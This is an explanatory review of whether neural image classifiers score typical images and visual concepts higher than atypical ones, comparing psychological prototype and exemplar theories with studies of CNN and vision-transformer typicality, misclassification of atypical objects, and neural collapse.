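# Do neural image classifiers respond more strongly to typical than to atypical visual concepts?

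## What the prototype hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. Most of the research described here concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same learned filters at every position of the image and are usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier also produces a number for every class, and these numbers can differ considerably between two pictures that it labels correctly. According to the prototype hypothesis, this difference arises because a classifier responds more strongly when a visual concept, such as an animal's ears or a car's wheels, has its most typical look than when it looks unusual.

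The idea comes from psychology. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be, and a prototype is the most typical or average member of a category. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* describes the prototype as a summary of the most common features, and possibly no actual bird matches the summary for birds. Machine learning also uses the word in a second sense, which can mislead. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it for pieces of training images that a network compares with parts of a new image. Such networks are designed to have prototypes, whereas the prototype hypothesis concerns ordinary classifiers, which are not.

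### Prototypes and remembered examples

Posner and Keele ran the classic experiment in 1968. People learned to classify distorted versions of a prototype dot pattern without seeing the prototype. According to the abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, participants then classified the prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. Those who had learned more varied patterns were also better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract information about the prototype from stored examples very efficiently, but they could not tell whether this happens during learning or only when the prototype first appears.

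Eleanor Rosch extended the question from dots to everyday categories. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that the members of a category differ in how closely they resemble its best examples. To measure this, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 32 students to rate 90 pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The instructions distinguished typicality from preference by explaining that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, whichever one would rather own. Another 150 students listed the attributes of the pictured objects. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of pictures in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each picture. The sums followed the typicality ratings closely, with rank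 correlations between 0.69 for lamps and 0.94 for cars, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In a companion experiment, typical objects also shared the fewest attributes with rival categories.

Typicality affects much of what people do with categories. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* reviews evidence that people confirm the membership of typical items faster, that children learn good examples before poor ones, and that adults name typical members first when they list a category. But Rosch calls talk of "the prototype" of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of how typical items are, and she warns that the typicality findings do not establish how people represent categories or what steps they go through in using them.

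Exemplar theory holds that people classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember, without using a prototype. In the version Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, the chance of answering "category A" equals the item's summed similarity to the stored A examples divided by its summed similarity to all stored examples. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1.

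A small calculation shows how this favors the prototype. Suppose items have four features, each coded 1 or 0, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A person has learned that 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 belong to A, and that 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 belong to B, but has never seen 1111, the prototype of A. This prototype differs from every A example in one feature and from every B example in three, so its summed similarity is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to A and 4 × 0.008 = 0.032 to B. The probability of answering "A" is 0.8/0.832, or 0.96. For the familiar item 1110, the sums are 1.12 and 0.12, and the probability is 0.90. Someone who stores no prototype can therefore classify the prototype better than an item from training.

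Laboratory studies with simple stimuli have mostly favoured exemplar theory, but in a study of photographs, prototype and exemplar models predicted human answers about equally well. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, and described each photograph by several sets of features, including features from CNNs. Their prototype models compared a photograph with the average of each category, while their exemplar models compared it with all of the category's roughly 1,000 members. Battleday and colleagues caution that training shapes a CNN's features so that straight boundaries separate the classes, which suits prototype models. However, the more flexible prototype models also predicted answers about as well as the exemplar models did when both used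 raw pixels, which are not shaped by training.

People may also change strategy as they learn. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reproduces a pattern in which learners first misclassify the exceptions to a category, as they would if they relied on a prototype, and later classify them correctly. But behaviour can be a poor guide to what a learner has stored. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) simulated language learners that memorise each verb separately and cannot generalise. In the noiseless version, 85% of runs nevertheless met a published criterion for having learned the general classes of verbs first. Similarly, a classifier could prefer typical images without containing anything that resembles a prototype, so the prototype hypothesis is better understood as a claim about a network's responses than about what it stores.

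### From pixels to class probability

What counts as a "response" depends on how a classifier works. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) describes OverFeat, a CNN that is fairly simple by later standards. It takes a 231 by 231 pixel colour image. The first layer passes 11 by 11 pixel filters over the image, producing 96 maps that each show how strongly one filter responded at each place. Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, and some layers also reduce the maps' resolution. Two further layers, without filters, condense the result into 4,096 numbers.

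These numbers are the image's features, and they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. As *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation* explains for CNNs in general, images that look alike lie at nearby points, so the closeness of two points is a measure of visual similarity.

The last step turns features into a class score, also called a logit. Every class has its own list of weights, one per feature, and the network multiplies and adds:

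class score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

Here each x is a feature of the image and each w is the class's weight for that feature. OverFeat computes 1,000 such scores, one per class. The softmax function then converts them into class probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total for all classes:

class probability = e^(score of this class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

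Training adjusts the filters and weights to make the probability of the correct label as high as possible across 1.2 million photographs, without using any human judgments of typicality.

Still, there is reason to expect something like a prototype. Lake and colleagues note that if a class's weights are regarded as its stored prototype, the class score measures how similar the image's features are to that prototype. This is an unusual measure of similarity, because doubling every feature of an image doubles its class score, even if the features already matched the weights exactly. A measure based on distance would be best at an exact match and get worse with any departure from it.

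### Three claims under one name

*Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (2024) defines a visual concept as a category of visual objects with common features. It describes a concept by a prototype and a scope, because apples, for example, can vary in colour, size and smoothness and still be apples. Tests of classifiers usually concern something smaller than the whole object, so "concept" here means a visual property or part that people can name, such as stripes, a beak or snow. A photograph of a fairly typical member of the class "zebra" can therefore show rather untypical examples of the concept "stripes".

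The prototype hypothesis consists of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The *image version* is that typical images of a class get higher scores than atypical ones. Researchers can test it on unaltered pictures by comparing the scores with human typicality ratings. The weakness of this test is that typical and atypical images differ in many ways at once. If photographers tend to put ordinary teapots on plain backgrounds and odd ones on cluttered shelves, the background alone could produce a correlation between scores and ratings. Atypical images are also a mixed group. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) points out that some are not close to the boundary with another class, so an image can be a poor example of a teapot without looking much like anything else.

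Under the *edit version*, making one concept look more typical while leaving the rest of the image unchanged raises the score. Testing this causal claim requires a concept edit, which is a change to the image meant to strengthen, remove or alter a single concept. The edit version can be false where the image version is true, as with the teapots, or true where the image version is false, if each concept has the predicted effect but other differences between images mask it. The difficulty is in changing only the one concept, because we learn little about it from an edit that also sharpens the outline or brightens the background.

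The *peak version* is the strictest. It holds that the response is highest at the prototype and falls when a concept is either weaker or stronger than is typical. Testing it requires exaggerating a concept past its typical strength, as a caricature does. This version is the closest to prototype theory in psychology, in which categorization depends on similarity to a central point. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a class score computed as a weighted sum.

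A concept may have more than one typical look, which complicates the peak version. Dogs' ears may stand up or hang down, but few people would call the average of the two, a half-folded ear, typical. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) discusses SUSTAIN, a psychological model that represents a category by a few clusters, a middle ground between a single prototype and a full set of remembered examples. A classifier with a similar structure would show several peaks, and an experiment limited to the area around the overall average could miss all of them.

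### A steady rise or a peak

A simple example shows what evidence the peak version needs. Let s be the strength of a concept, such as the contrast of a zebra's stripes, with a typical value of 2. A readout is a rule that turns s into a class score. The linear readout gives 3s − 1, and the distance-to-prototype readout gives 5 − 3(s − 2)².

| Concept strength | Linear readout | Distance-to-prototype readout |
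|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (weak) | 2 | 2 |
| s = 2 (typical) | 5 | 5 |
| s = 3 (exaggerated) | 8 | 2 |

Both readouts are higher for the typical concept than for the weak one, by the same amount. They differ only in the exaggerated case, so an experiment that compared only weak and typical stripes would confirm the edit version but leave the peak version undecided, however many images it used.

The exaggeration also has to be large enough to distinguish the two readouts. At s = 2.1 the linear readout gives 5.3 and the distance readout 4.97, and noise in the editing could easily hide that difference. The score might also rise up to the typical strength and then stay flat, or peak beyond it, say at s = 2.5. Testing several strengths on each side of the prototype is therefore much more informative than testing only three strengths. Even a clear fall in the score would need interpretation, because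 a strongly exaggerated picture may look unnatural in ways unrelated to the concept.

The linear readout does not follow from the formula for the class score, so experiments are needed to find the shape of the response. The score is linear in the features of the last layer, but those features depend on the image through all the earlier layers. For example, a filter might respond most to stripes of medium width and less to wider ones, and a linear last step would pass that peak on to the score.

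Network features do show distance-based patterns when researchers measure distance directly. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) uses three families of invented creatures that morph gradually from one extreme to another. It compares each creature with the one at the midpoint, using features from ResNet, a widely used CNN. Similarity is highest at the midpoint, as it must be when the midpoint is compared with itself, and falls smoothly and about equally towards both ends. The smooth, even fall is more informative than the peak, although the researchers chose the range of creatures partly to obtain it. They computed this similarity from the features, and the score the network gives to a class may not follow the same pattern.

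The same distinction matters in studies of the human brain. For *Typicality sharpens category representations in object-selective cortex* (2016), Iordan, Greene and colleagues scanned volunteers as they viewed photographs of 64 kinds of objects in eight categories, such as dogs and planes. In a region that responds to objects, the most typical kinds produced patterns of activity closer to the category's average pattern than the least typical kinds did. Early visual areas showed no such effect. The researchers measured closeness by correlation, which ignores the overall level of activity. Their result therefore supports the idea that typical things lie near the centre of a category, but does not show whether they produce a stronger response.

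### Class score or class probability

The last choice is whether to report the class score or the class probability, and it can change the conclusion. In the linear readout example, suppose there is only one rival class, with a score fixed at 0. When the concept goes from weak to typical, the class score rises from 2 to 5 and the class probability rises from 0.881 to 0.993. When it goes from typical to exaggerated, the score rises from 5 to 8, but the probability rises only to 0.9997. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a response that climbs at a constant rate looks as if it levels off at the prototype when it is plotted as a probability.

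The probability of a class can also change when its score does not. If an edit leaves the score of "zebra" at 5 but raises that of the rival class from 0 to 4, the probability of "zebra" drops from 0.993 to 0.731. An experimenter who saw only the probability might conclude that the edit had made the zebra less zebra-like, when it had actually made the picture more like something else. Reporting the class score largely avoids this problem, but Lake and colleagues observe that networks are trained to tell classes apart, so even the raw score of one class may reflect an image's resemblance to others. Adding the same amount to every class's score also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a rise in one score means little if all the others rose equally. Recording the scores of the main rival classes as well addresses both concerns.

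People's typicality judgments can also differ from their classifications. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reanalysed an experiment by Bourne in which people learned a category of geometric shapes. Shapes with exactly one of two critical features always belonged to the category. In one condition, shapes with both features belonged to it three times out of four. Late in training, participants in that condition classified shapes with both features as members 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for shapes with one feature. Yet they later chose the shapes with both features as the better examples in 71% of comparisons. Nosofsky proposes that typicality judgments depend on an item's similarity to the category itself, while classification depends on that similarity relative to the item's similarity to rival categories.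 In a neural classifier, the class score roughly corresponds to the first measure and the class probability to the second.

The score for a class can even have a peak when its probability has none. Suppose a classifier scores each class by the negative squared distance between the strength s and that class's prototype, and that the target class has its prototype at s = 2 and its only rival at s = 0. At strengths 1, 2 and 3, the target's score is −1, 0 and −1, which peaks at the prototype, while the rival's score is −1, −4 and −9. The squared terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving a gap of 4s − 4. The same cancellation is why the simpler prototype models of Battleday and colleagues draw straight boundaries between categories. The probability of the target class depends only on the gap, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.982 to 0.9997, and a test that recorded only the probability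 would miss the peak in the score.

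## Human typicality ratings compared with network scores

The image version of the prototype hypothesis is the easiest to test because it requires only photographs, people to rate them and a trained network. Lake and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2015. Their networks are now old, but their result is still the usual starting point, and later studies have both built on it and disputed it.

### Sixteen pictures of each object

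Lake and colleagues picked eight ImageNet classes that most people know well: banana, bathtub, coffee mug, envelope, pillow, soap dispenser, table lamp and teapot. Many other classes, such as wire-haired fox terrier, would not have worked because few people could judge how typical an example is. For each class, the researchers found 16 photographs through Google. They looked for as much variety as possible, but every photograph had to show a single large object from a standard angle with nothing in front of it. They also avoided pictures from the training set, since a network might give those high scores merely because it had been trained on them.

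Thirty people in the United States then rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category, using the instructions and seven-point scale of Rosch and Mervis. The ratings were very consistent. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two halves, the rank correlation between the halves' mean ratings averaged 0.92, which is roughly the highest correlation with the ratings that any model could reach.

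The three networks were OverFeat, AlexNet (the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition) and GoogLeNet (a deeper and more accurate CNN from 2014). Lake and colleagues measured typicality in each network by both the class score and the class probability. For comparison, they also tested an older kind of image classifier without a neural network. It counts how often each of 1,000 small local patterns occurs in a picture and uses a linear rule to turn the counts into a confidence for each category. The table gives the rank correlations with the human ratings, using class probability for the networks.

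| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
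| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

With class scores instead of probabilities, the averages were 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. The choice made little difference here, though in principle it can reverse a conclusion.

Since nobody trained these networks to predict typicality, the averages are good evidence for the image version, at least for household objects. The figures for single categories are much less certain. With only 16 pictures, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.87, and none of the teapot correlations differs reliably from zero.

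The older classifier's poor results suggest that a large set of training photographs is not enough to produce human-like typicality. Lake and colleagues could not tell whether the networks did better because they were CNNs or because they were accurate classifiers, since no other kind of system was as accurate at the time. However, accuracy does not seem to be the whole explanation. In competition, a group of GoogLeNet networks made fewer than half as many errors as a group of AlexNet networks, yet GoogLeNet was no better at predicting typicality.

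Some disagreements between people and networks followed a pattern. People rated clean yellow bananas highest, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the pictures with an ideal banana, which most real bananas don't match. People found rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, but OverFeat ranked them the other way round. The ImageNet training set contains few bed pillows. In a few other cases, the network's top answer was a different class, such as "dining table" for a red bathtub.

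### Equal scores for pictures that look different

A correlation of 0.67 allows many exceptions. In *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021), Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos argued that the exceptions make the class score a problematic measure of typicality. Using two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet50, they found pictures from the same ImageNet class that had equal class scores but did not look equally typical. An earlier paper on the same method, *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019), gives an example from the class "Persian cat". One of the five pictures closest to the class's prototype and one of the five furthest from it both had a class score of about 2.

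Vidal Pino and colleagues proposed a weighted distance instead. They average the last-layer features of the typical pictures in a class, and then measure how far a new picture is from that average:

distance = |w₁| × |x₁ − m₁| + |w₂| × |x₂ − m₂| + …

Here x and w are the same features and weights as in the class score, and each m is a feature's average value among typical pictures. A feature that strongly affects the class score therefore also strongly affects the distance.

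Suppose a class score is the weighted sum of two features, each with a weight of 1, and typical pictures average 3 on each feature. A picture with features 3 and 3 has a score of 6 and a distance of 0 from this average. A picture with features 6 and 0 also has a score of 6, but its distance is 6. The scores match because a surplus of one feature makes up for the lack of the other. In a picture of a cat, for example, a lot of fluffy fur might make up for a hidden face.

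For real pictures, the two measures were only weakly related, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. Vidal Pino and colleagues observed that pictures looked less typical as the distance grew, but found no general pattern for the class score.

However, they had no human typicality ratings and relied on inspecting examples themselves, so their evidence is much weaker than that of Lake and colleagues. Without ratings, they also chose which pictures were typical enough to average into prototypes by taking those with a class probability of at least 98%, so their proposed replacement for the class score still depends on class scores. They also object that changes to a picture too small for people to notice can alter its class score drastically. But such changes work by altering the picture's features, which are also used to compute the distance.

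Vidal Pino and colleagues also built networks that classify by this distance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a small CNN averaged 69.5% accuracy with an ordinary last step and 75.9% with the best distance-based one. A network can evidently classify well by distance to a prototype, but this result does not show whether ordinary classifiers do anything similar.

*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) directly compares scores and distances using human judgments of the same pictures. It is the closest thing to a modern replication of Lake and colleagues' 2015 study. Inbar and Golan reanalysed an experiment in which people saw five pictures from a category and chose the most and the least typical. Each set of pictures had at least 30 responses, and the analysis covered 785 categories, about a hundred times as many as the 2015 study.

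Inbar and Golan used five vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. One was trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and the others were trained on pictures with captions or on pictures alone. Inbar and Golan then applied three rules for judging typicality to each network's features. The prototype rule uses closeness to the category's average, and the exemplar rule uses closeness to many known members. The linear rule uses a weighted sum of features, like an ordinary class score, and favours extreme pictures over central ones.

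The prototype rule with the ImageNet classifier's features was the best of the 15 combinations, predicting both of a person's choices 15.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, since there are 20 possible pairs of choices. The human limit, measured by predicting one person's choices from everyone else's, was 32.75%. The best combination was therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human limit.

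This confirms that network features carry information about typicality across a wide range of categories. It does not settle whether the class score or the distance is the better measure, because the best combination was not significantly better than all the others. The linear rule was clearly the most accurate at classifying pictures but not the best at predicting typicality. Inbar and Golan also simulated human answers from each combination and found that only the combination that generated the answers could predict them as well as possible. The 15 combinations therefore make different predictions, and an experiment with more than their one set of five pictures per category might distinguish them.

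Two other recent results suggest that how well a network matches human judgments depends on its type and training. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, people chose examples to represent a whole category, and a vision transformer's features predicted their choices better than ResNet's did. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* covers pictures of human actions instead of objects. Distances between the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, accounted well for people's responses. A smaller version of CLIP and a network trained only on pictures did worse.

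### Typical pictures and typical kinds of thing

A photo of an ordinary-looking penguin is a typical picture of a penguin, even though a penguin is not a typical bird. Lake and colleagues studied the typicality of pictures, whereas Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, studied the typicality of kinds of things and found far lower correlations.

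The comparison covered 27 categories, including birds, kitchen utensils and weather. The human data came from an earlier survey in which 250 people had 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they could. A robin's typicality as a bird, for example, was measured by how many people named it when asked for birds, not by ratings of pictures.

Vemuri and colleagues measured typicality in ten vision architectures trained on ImageNet, some of them in several sizes. They collected pictures of each category member from Google and, in most categories, replaced the backgrounds with plain white. They removed the last step of each network, which produces the class scores, and averaged the features of all the pictures of robins, all the pictures of penguins, and so on for each kind of bird. The average of these averages served as the bird prototype. A robin's typicality was the cosine similarity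 between the robin average and the bird prototype, which depends on the relative sizes of the features but not on their overall size.

The average correlation with the human data was highest for ViT-Huge, a large vision transformer, at 0.146. AlexNet, the oldest network in the study, was nearly as high at 0.140, and InceptionV3 was lowest at 0.015. Vemuri and colleagues report an overall mean of 0.037, but their figures for the individual networks average about 0.07. Both means are close to zero, and the correlation varied widely from category to category.

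An earlier study by Varma and other colleagues was only slightly more encouraging. In *Typicality Gradients in Computer Vision Models* (2022), Upadhyay, Mittal and Varma tested several typicality measures on one CNN, VGG19. Similarity to the category average agreed best with people's ratings, but the correlation for birds was only 0.32 and was not statistically significant.

The gap between these results and those of Lake and colleagues has several possible reasons, but the most important is probably the difference in the human data. How often people name a bird in 30 seconds depends on how familiar they are with it and how often they talk about it, and little of that is visible in a photograph. Models that processed only the names did much better than the vision networks, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Within CLIP, too, features for the names did better than features for the pictures,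 with correlations of 0.41 and 0.27.

Averaging the pictures also removed the differences that Lake and colleagues had measured. A classifier could give ordinary robins much higher scores than odd-looking robins, as the image version predicts, without affecting the result. But using single pictures would not have solved the problem. When Vemuri and colleagues tried one random picture of each bird with VGG19, the correlation ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 over 100 attempts, because the result depended on which robin or penguin they picked.

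Using distances instead of class scores probably explains less. Lake and colleagues also compared each picture with the average features of its class, and in the last layer this predicted human ratings as well as the class score did. Inbar and Golan found no reliable difference either. The white backgrounds may have mattered more, since the networks had learned from natural photographs. Vemuri and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that the networks rely too much on texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

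### Breeds, dogs and the ImageNet classes

Categories such as "bird" and "dog" pose a further problem, because ImageNet mostly has narrower classes. It has 120 classes for breeds of dog but no class for dogs in general, so a network trained on it has no single class score for "dog". Researchers have to construct one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* combines the breeds as follows:

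dog score = log(sum of e^(score) over dog classes) − log(sum of e^(score) over all other classes)

The choice of method can change which picture counts as more typical. Suppose one photograph has a score of 8 for "golden retriever" and 0 for the other 119 breeds, while another has a score of 6 for ten different breeds and 0 for the rest. The retriever has the higher score for a single breed, but the first term of the formula is about 8.04 for the retriever and 8.33 for the other dog. If the two photographs have equal scores for everything that is not a dog, the second therefore counts as more dog-like. A dog that could belong to any of ten breeds would be a good example of a dog despite being a poor example of each breed.

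In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) examined 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including CNNs, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. For each network, they looked for the prototype and the anti-prototype, or least typical member, of broad categories such as birds and fish. They developed three methods for this. One depends on a random starting point, and its code, published under the name of their institute (iitis, 2024), repeats the search 500 times for each network and category. They also mapped the categories to show which members are central for a given network.

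Filus and Domańska report in *What is the doggest dog?* that typicality is similar across architectures to a significant degree, and that the networks' prototypes largely match human judgments. Vemuri and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion, although both studies concern kinds of thing rather than individual pictures. One difference is that Filus and Domańska looked for the most and least typical members, while a rank correlation also counts every disagreement in between, where two rankings with the same extremes can still differ widely.

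The similarity between the 42 networks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all of them learned from ImageNet. If ImageNet's photographs make one kind of dog look typical, many networks could arrive at the same prototype for that reason. Researchers would need networks trained on other collections to show that the shared prototype reflects something about dogs and not about ImageNet.

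The studies so far compare as follows.

| Study | What people judged | What the researchers took from the network | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Single pictures | Class score or probability | Average correlation of 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Vidal Pino and colleagues | No human ratings | Class score and weighted distance | Equal scores for pictures that look different |
| Inbar and Golan | Sets of five pictures | Distance, density or linear score | 15.3% of choices predicted, against 5% by guessing |
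| Vemuri and colleagues | Kinds of thing, by naming | Similarity to the category average | Average correlation of 0.015 to 0.146 |
| Filus and Domańska | Broad categories | Prototypes and anti-prototypes | Broad match with people |

The image version of the hypothesis generally has the most support when people rate the same pictures that the network processes. This is also its fairest test, because the hypothesis concerns how things look.

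### Errors on atypical objects

If typical pictures get higher scores, classifiers should make more mistakes on atypical ones. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016), Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman tested five CNNs on pictures of abnormal-looking aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas. People can identify these objects correctly, but AlexNet's top answer was wrong for 75% of these pictures, compared with 38% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

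Part of this increase could come from switching to a new set of pictures. As a check, the researchers also tested AlexNet on new pictures that looked typical, and it misclassified 49.5% of them. The change of pictures thus accounts for about 11 percentage points, and the error rate was a further 25 points higher for atypical objects than for typical ones. More accurate networks did not close the gap. VGG-19 made fewer errors than AlexNet on ordinary pictures (30.5%) but slightly more on atypical objects (76%).

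Unusual material can have an even larger effect. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on photographs of 20 glass figurines of animals and everyday objects. People could name the figurines, but neither network's top answer was correct for any of them.

These failures fit the image version, but a network can also choose the wrong class because that class scores high, even when the correct class's score is not unusually low. Saleh and colleagues show several atypical objects that a network assigned to the wrong class with a probability of 100%. So an atypical image sometimes produces a strong response for the wrong class.

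Saleh and colleagues also tested whether a network would classify atypical objects more accurately if its training took typicality into account. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows when the network gives wrong answers. Normally every picture counts equally towards the loss, but Saleh and colleagues multiplied each picture's loss by a weight that depended on the picture's typicality. They mostly estimated typicality with a separate statistical model of the training pictures instead of human ratings. They retrained the last layer of AlexNet with this weighted loss on about 16,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten passes through these pictures.

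| Pictures with the most weight | Atypical test pictures | Typical test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 65.18 | 83.51 |
| Chosen at random | 66.45 | 83.84 |
| Typical | 68.58 | 79.90 |
| Atypical | 70.65 | 84.07 |
| Both very typical and very atypical | 71.52 | 83.45 |
| High class probability | 69.53 | 85.82 |

Giving more weight to typical pictures improved accuracy on atypical objects, as one might expect from theories of prototype learning. Giving more weight to atypical pictures improved it slightly more, without reducing accuracy on typical ones. Emphasising both extremes worked best for atypical objects. In a repeat of the experiment with pictures from PASCAL, another collection, the same scheme raised accuracy on atypical objects from 48.4% to 56.4%.

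These results therefore don't show that networks simply need to learn better prototypes. Saleh and colleagues think the weights help because they give the network information about how the pictures in a class are distributed, whereas ordinary training concentrates on the borders between classes. The weighting schemes' results often differ by only a point or two and have no error ranges, so their exact order may not mean much.

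### Why a correlation cannot show what causes the score

Even if typical teapots get higher scores, the version of the claim about edits may be false, because typical photographs are also more likely to show the object centred, well lit and free of clutter.

Suppose a teapot's shape has no effect on a classifier's class score, but a plain background adds 2 points. If 80% of typical teapots and 30% of atypical ones have a plain background, typical teapots will score 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point higher on average.

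There is evidence that typical and atypical images often differ in other ways too. According to *Category systems for real-world scenes*, overall colour and spatial layout predict the category of typical scenes better than that of atypical ones. A classifier that used only colour and layout could therefore do better on typical scenes without identifying any objects. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) ranks ImageNet pictures by how consistently different networks represent them. The pictures at the top are clear and typical of their class, while those at the bottom tend to be ambiguous, cluttered or atypical. So it is hard to find ordinary photographs that differ only in typicality.

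Classifiers also learn about objects' surroundings. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, compared the lists of weights that networks use for different classes. In all five example networks, "alp" was among the five classes most similar to "ski". In four of them, "scuba diver" was among the five most similar to "tiger shark". A scuba diver does not look much like a shark, but both appear in blue water. If typical pictures of sharks show more blue water than atypical ones, the typical ones may get higher scores partly because of the water.

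Lake and colleagues reduced some of these problems by choosing large, unobstructed objects in standard views, and Vemuri and colleagues removed most backgrounds. Researchers could also compare only pictures with similar lighting, or adjust for clutter statistically, but they can adjust only for differences they have thought of and measured. Even if the pictures were perfectly matched, the teapots in them would differ in several concepts at once, since an unusual teapot may have an odd spout, handle and colour.

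Frequency in the training data is harder to deal with, because it is a property of the collection and not of the picture. ImageNet's photographs came from search engines, and if these return mostly ordinary-looking objects, a network trains on more typical examples than atypical ones. Its high scores for typical objects could then reflect frequency alone. The pillows in the 2015 study are a rare case where the more typical objects were not the more frequent ones. People considered bed pillows typical, but the training set contained few of them, and OverFeat ranked them below the couch pillows. This is what one would expect if frequency matters more than human typicality, although a single category with 16 pictures is weak evidence.

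Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, retrained three CNNs on patterns of nine dots, which avoid the differences in lighting, background and clutter found in photographs. As in the original experiment, the prototypes appeared only in the test. People classified the prototypes about as well as the patterns they had studied, but none of the networks did. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 did classify the prototypes more accurately than other new patterns, which the researchers call a possible weak bias towards prototypes. ResNet-18 was no better on prototypes than on mildly distorted new patterns. Any such bias could come from the prototypes' typicality or from their similarity to the training patterns, which were all distortions of the prototypes.

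## Class averages and prototypes inside a trained network

A correlation between class scores and typicality ratings would be less surprising if something inside an ordinary classifier worked like a prototype, but the correlation alone does not show how the network computes its scores. The obvious candidate for a prototype is the average of a class's features. There is good evidence that features cluster around these averages, but mostly for images the network was trained on.

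### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training CNNs after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on their training images. Training still changes a network at this stage, because it rewards a higher probability for the correct label even if that label is already the top answer. The researchers used three families of CNN and seven collections of images, from handwritten digits (MNIST) to a subset of ImageNet. They observed four gradual changes, which they call neural collapse:

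1. The features of the training images in each class moved closer to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means became symmetrical. Measured from the average of all classes, they approached the same length, and every pair approached the same angle, as wide as possible. With three classes, the means would form an equilateral triangle.
3. Each class's list of weights came to point in the same direction as its class mean.
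4. The network increasingly chose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's features.

Papyan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the last two changes follow from the first two. It is easy to see why a weighted sum can end up choosing the nearest mean. Let x be an image's features and m a class mean, both measured from the overall average. The squared distance between them is

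|x − m|² = |x|² − 2(x · m) + |m|²

Here x · m means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, as in a class score. The term |x|² is the same for every class, and so is |m|² once all the means have the same length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest x · m. If each class's weights are proportional to its mean, the class with the nearest mean also has the highest score.

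Complete collapse would contradict the image version of the prototype hypothesis for training images. If every training picture of a teapot had the same features, they would all get the same class score, however odd some of the teapots looked. Typicality can affect the score only through the differences that remain between the features of images in the same class.

Choosing the class with the nearest mean also doesn't imply that the class's score is highest at that mean. Suppose two classes have means at 3 and −3 on a line, and the score for the first class is an image's position on the line. An image at the first class's mean scores 3. An image at 6 is still nearest to that mean, but it scores 6 despite being further away. So a collapsed network can behave like the linear readout, with scores that keep rising past the average.

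### New images and ordinary training

Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking spread of features only on training images. They checked the nearest-mean rule on new images too, and the networks' choices increasingly agreed with it as training went on. That agreement doesn't show that the spread also shrinks on new images, because an image can be nearest to the right mean and still be far from it.

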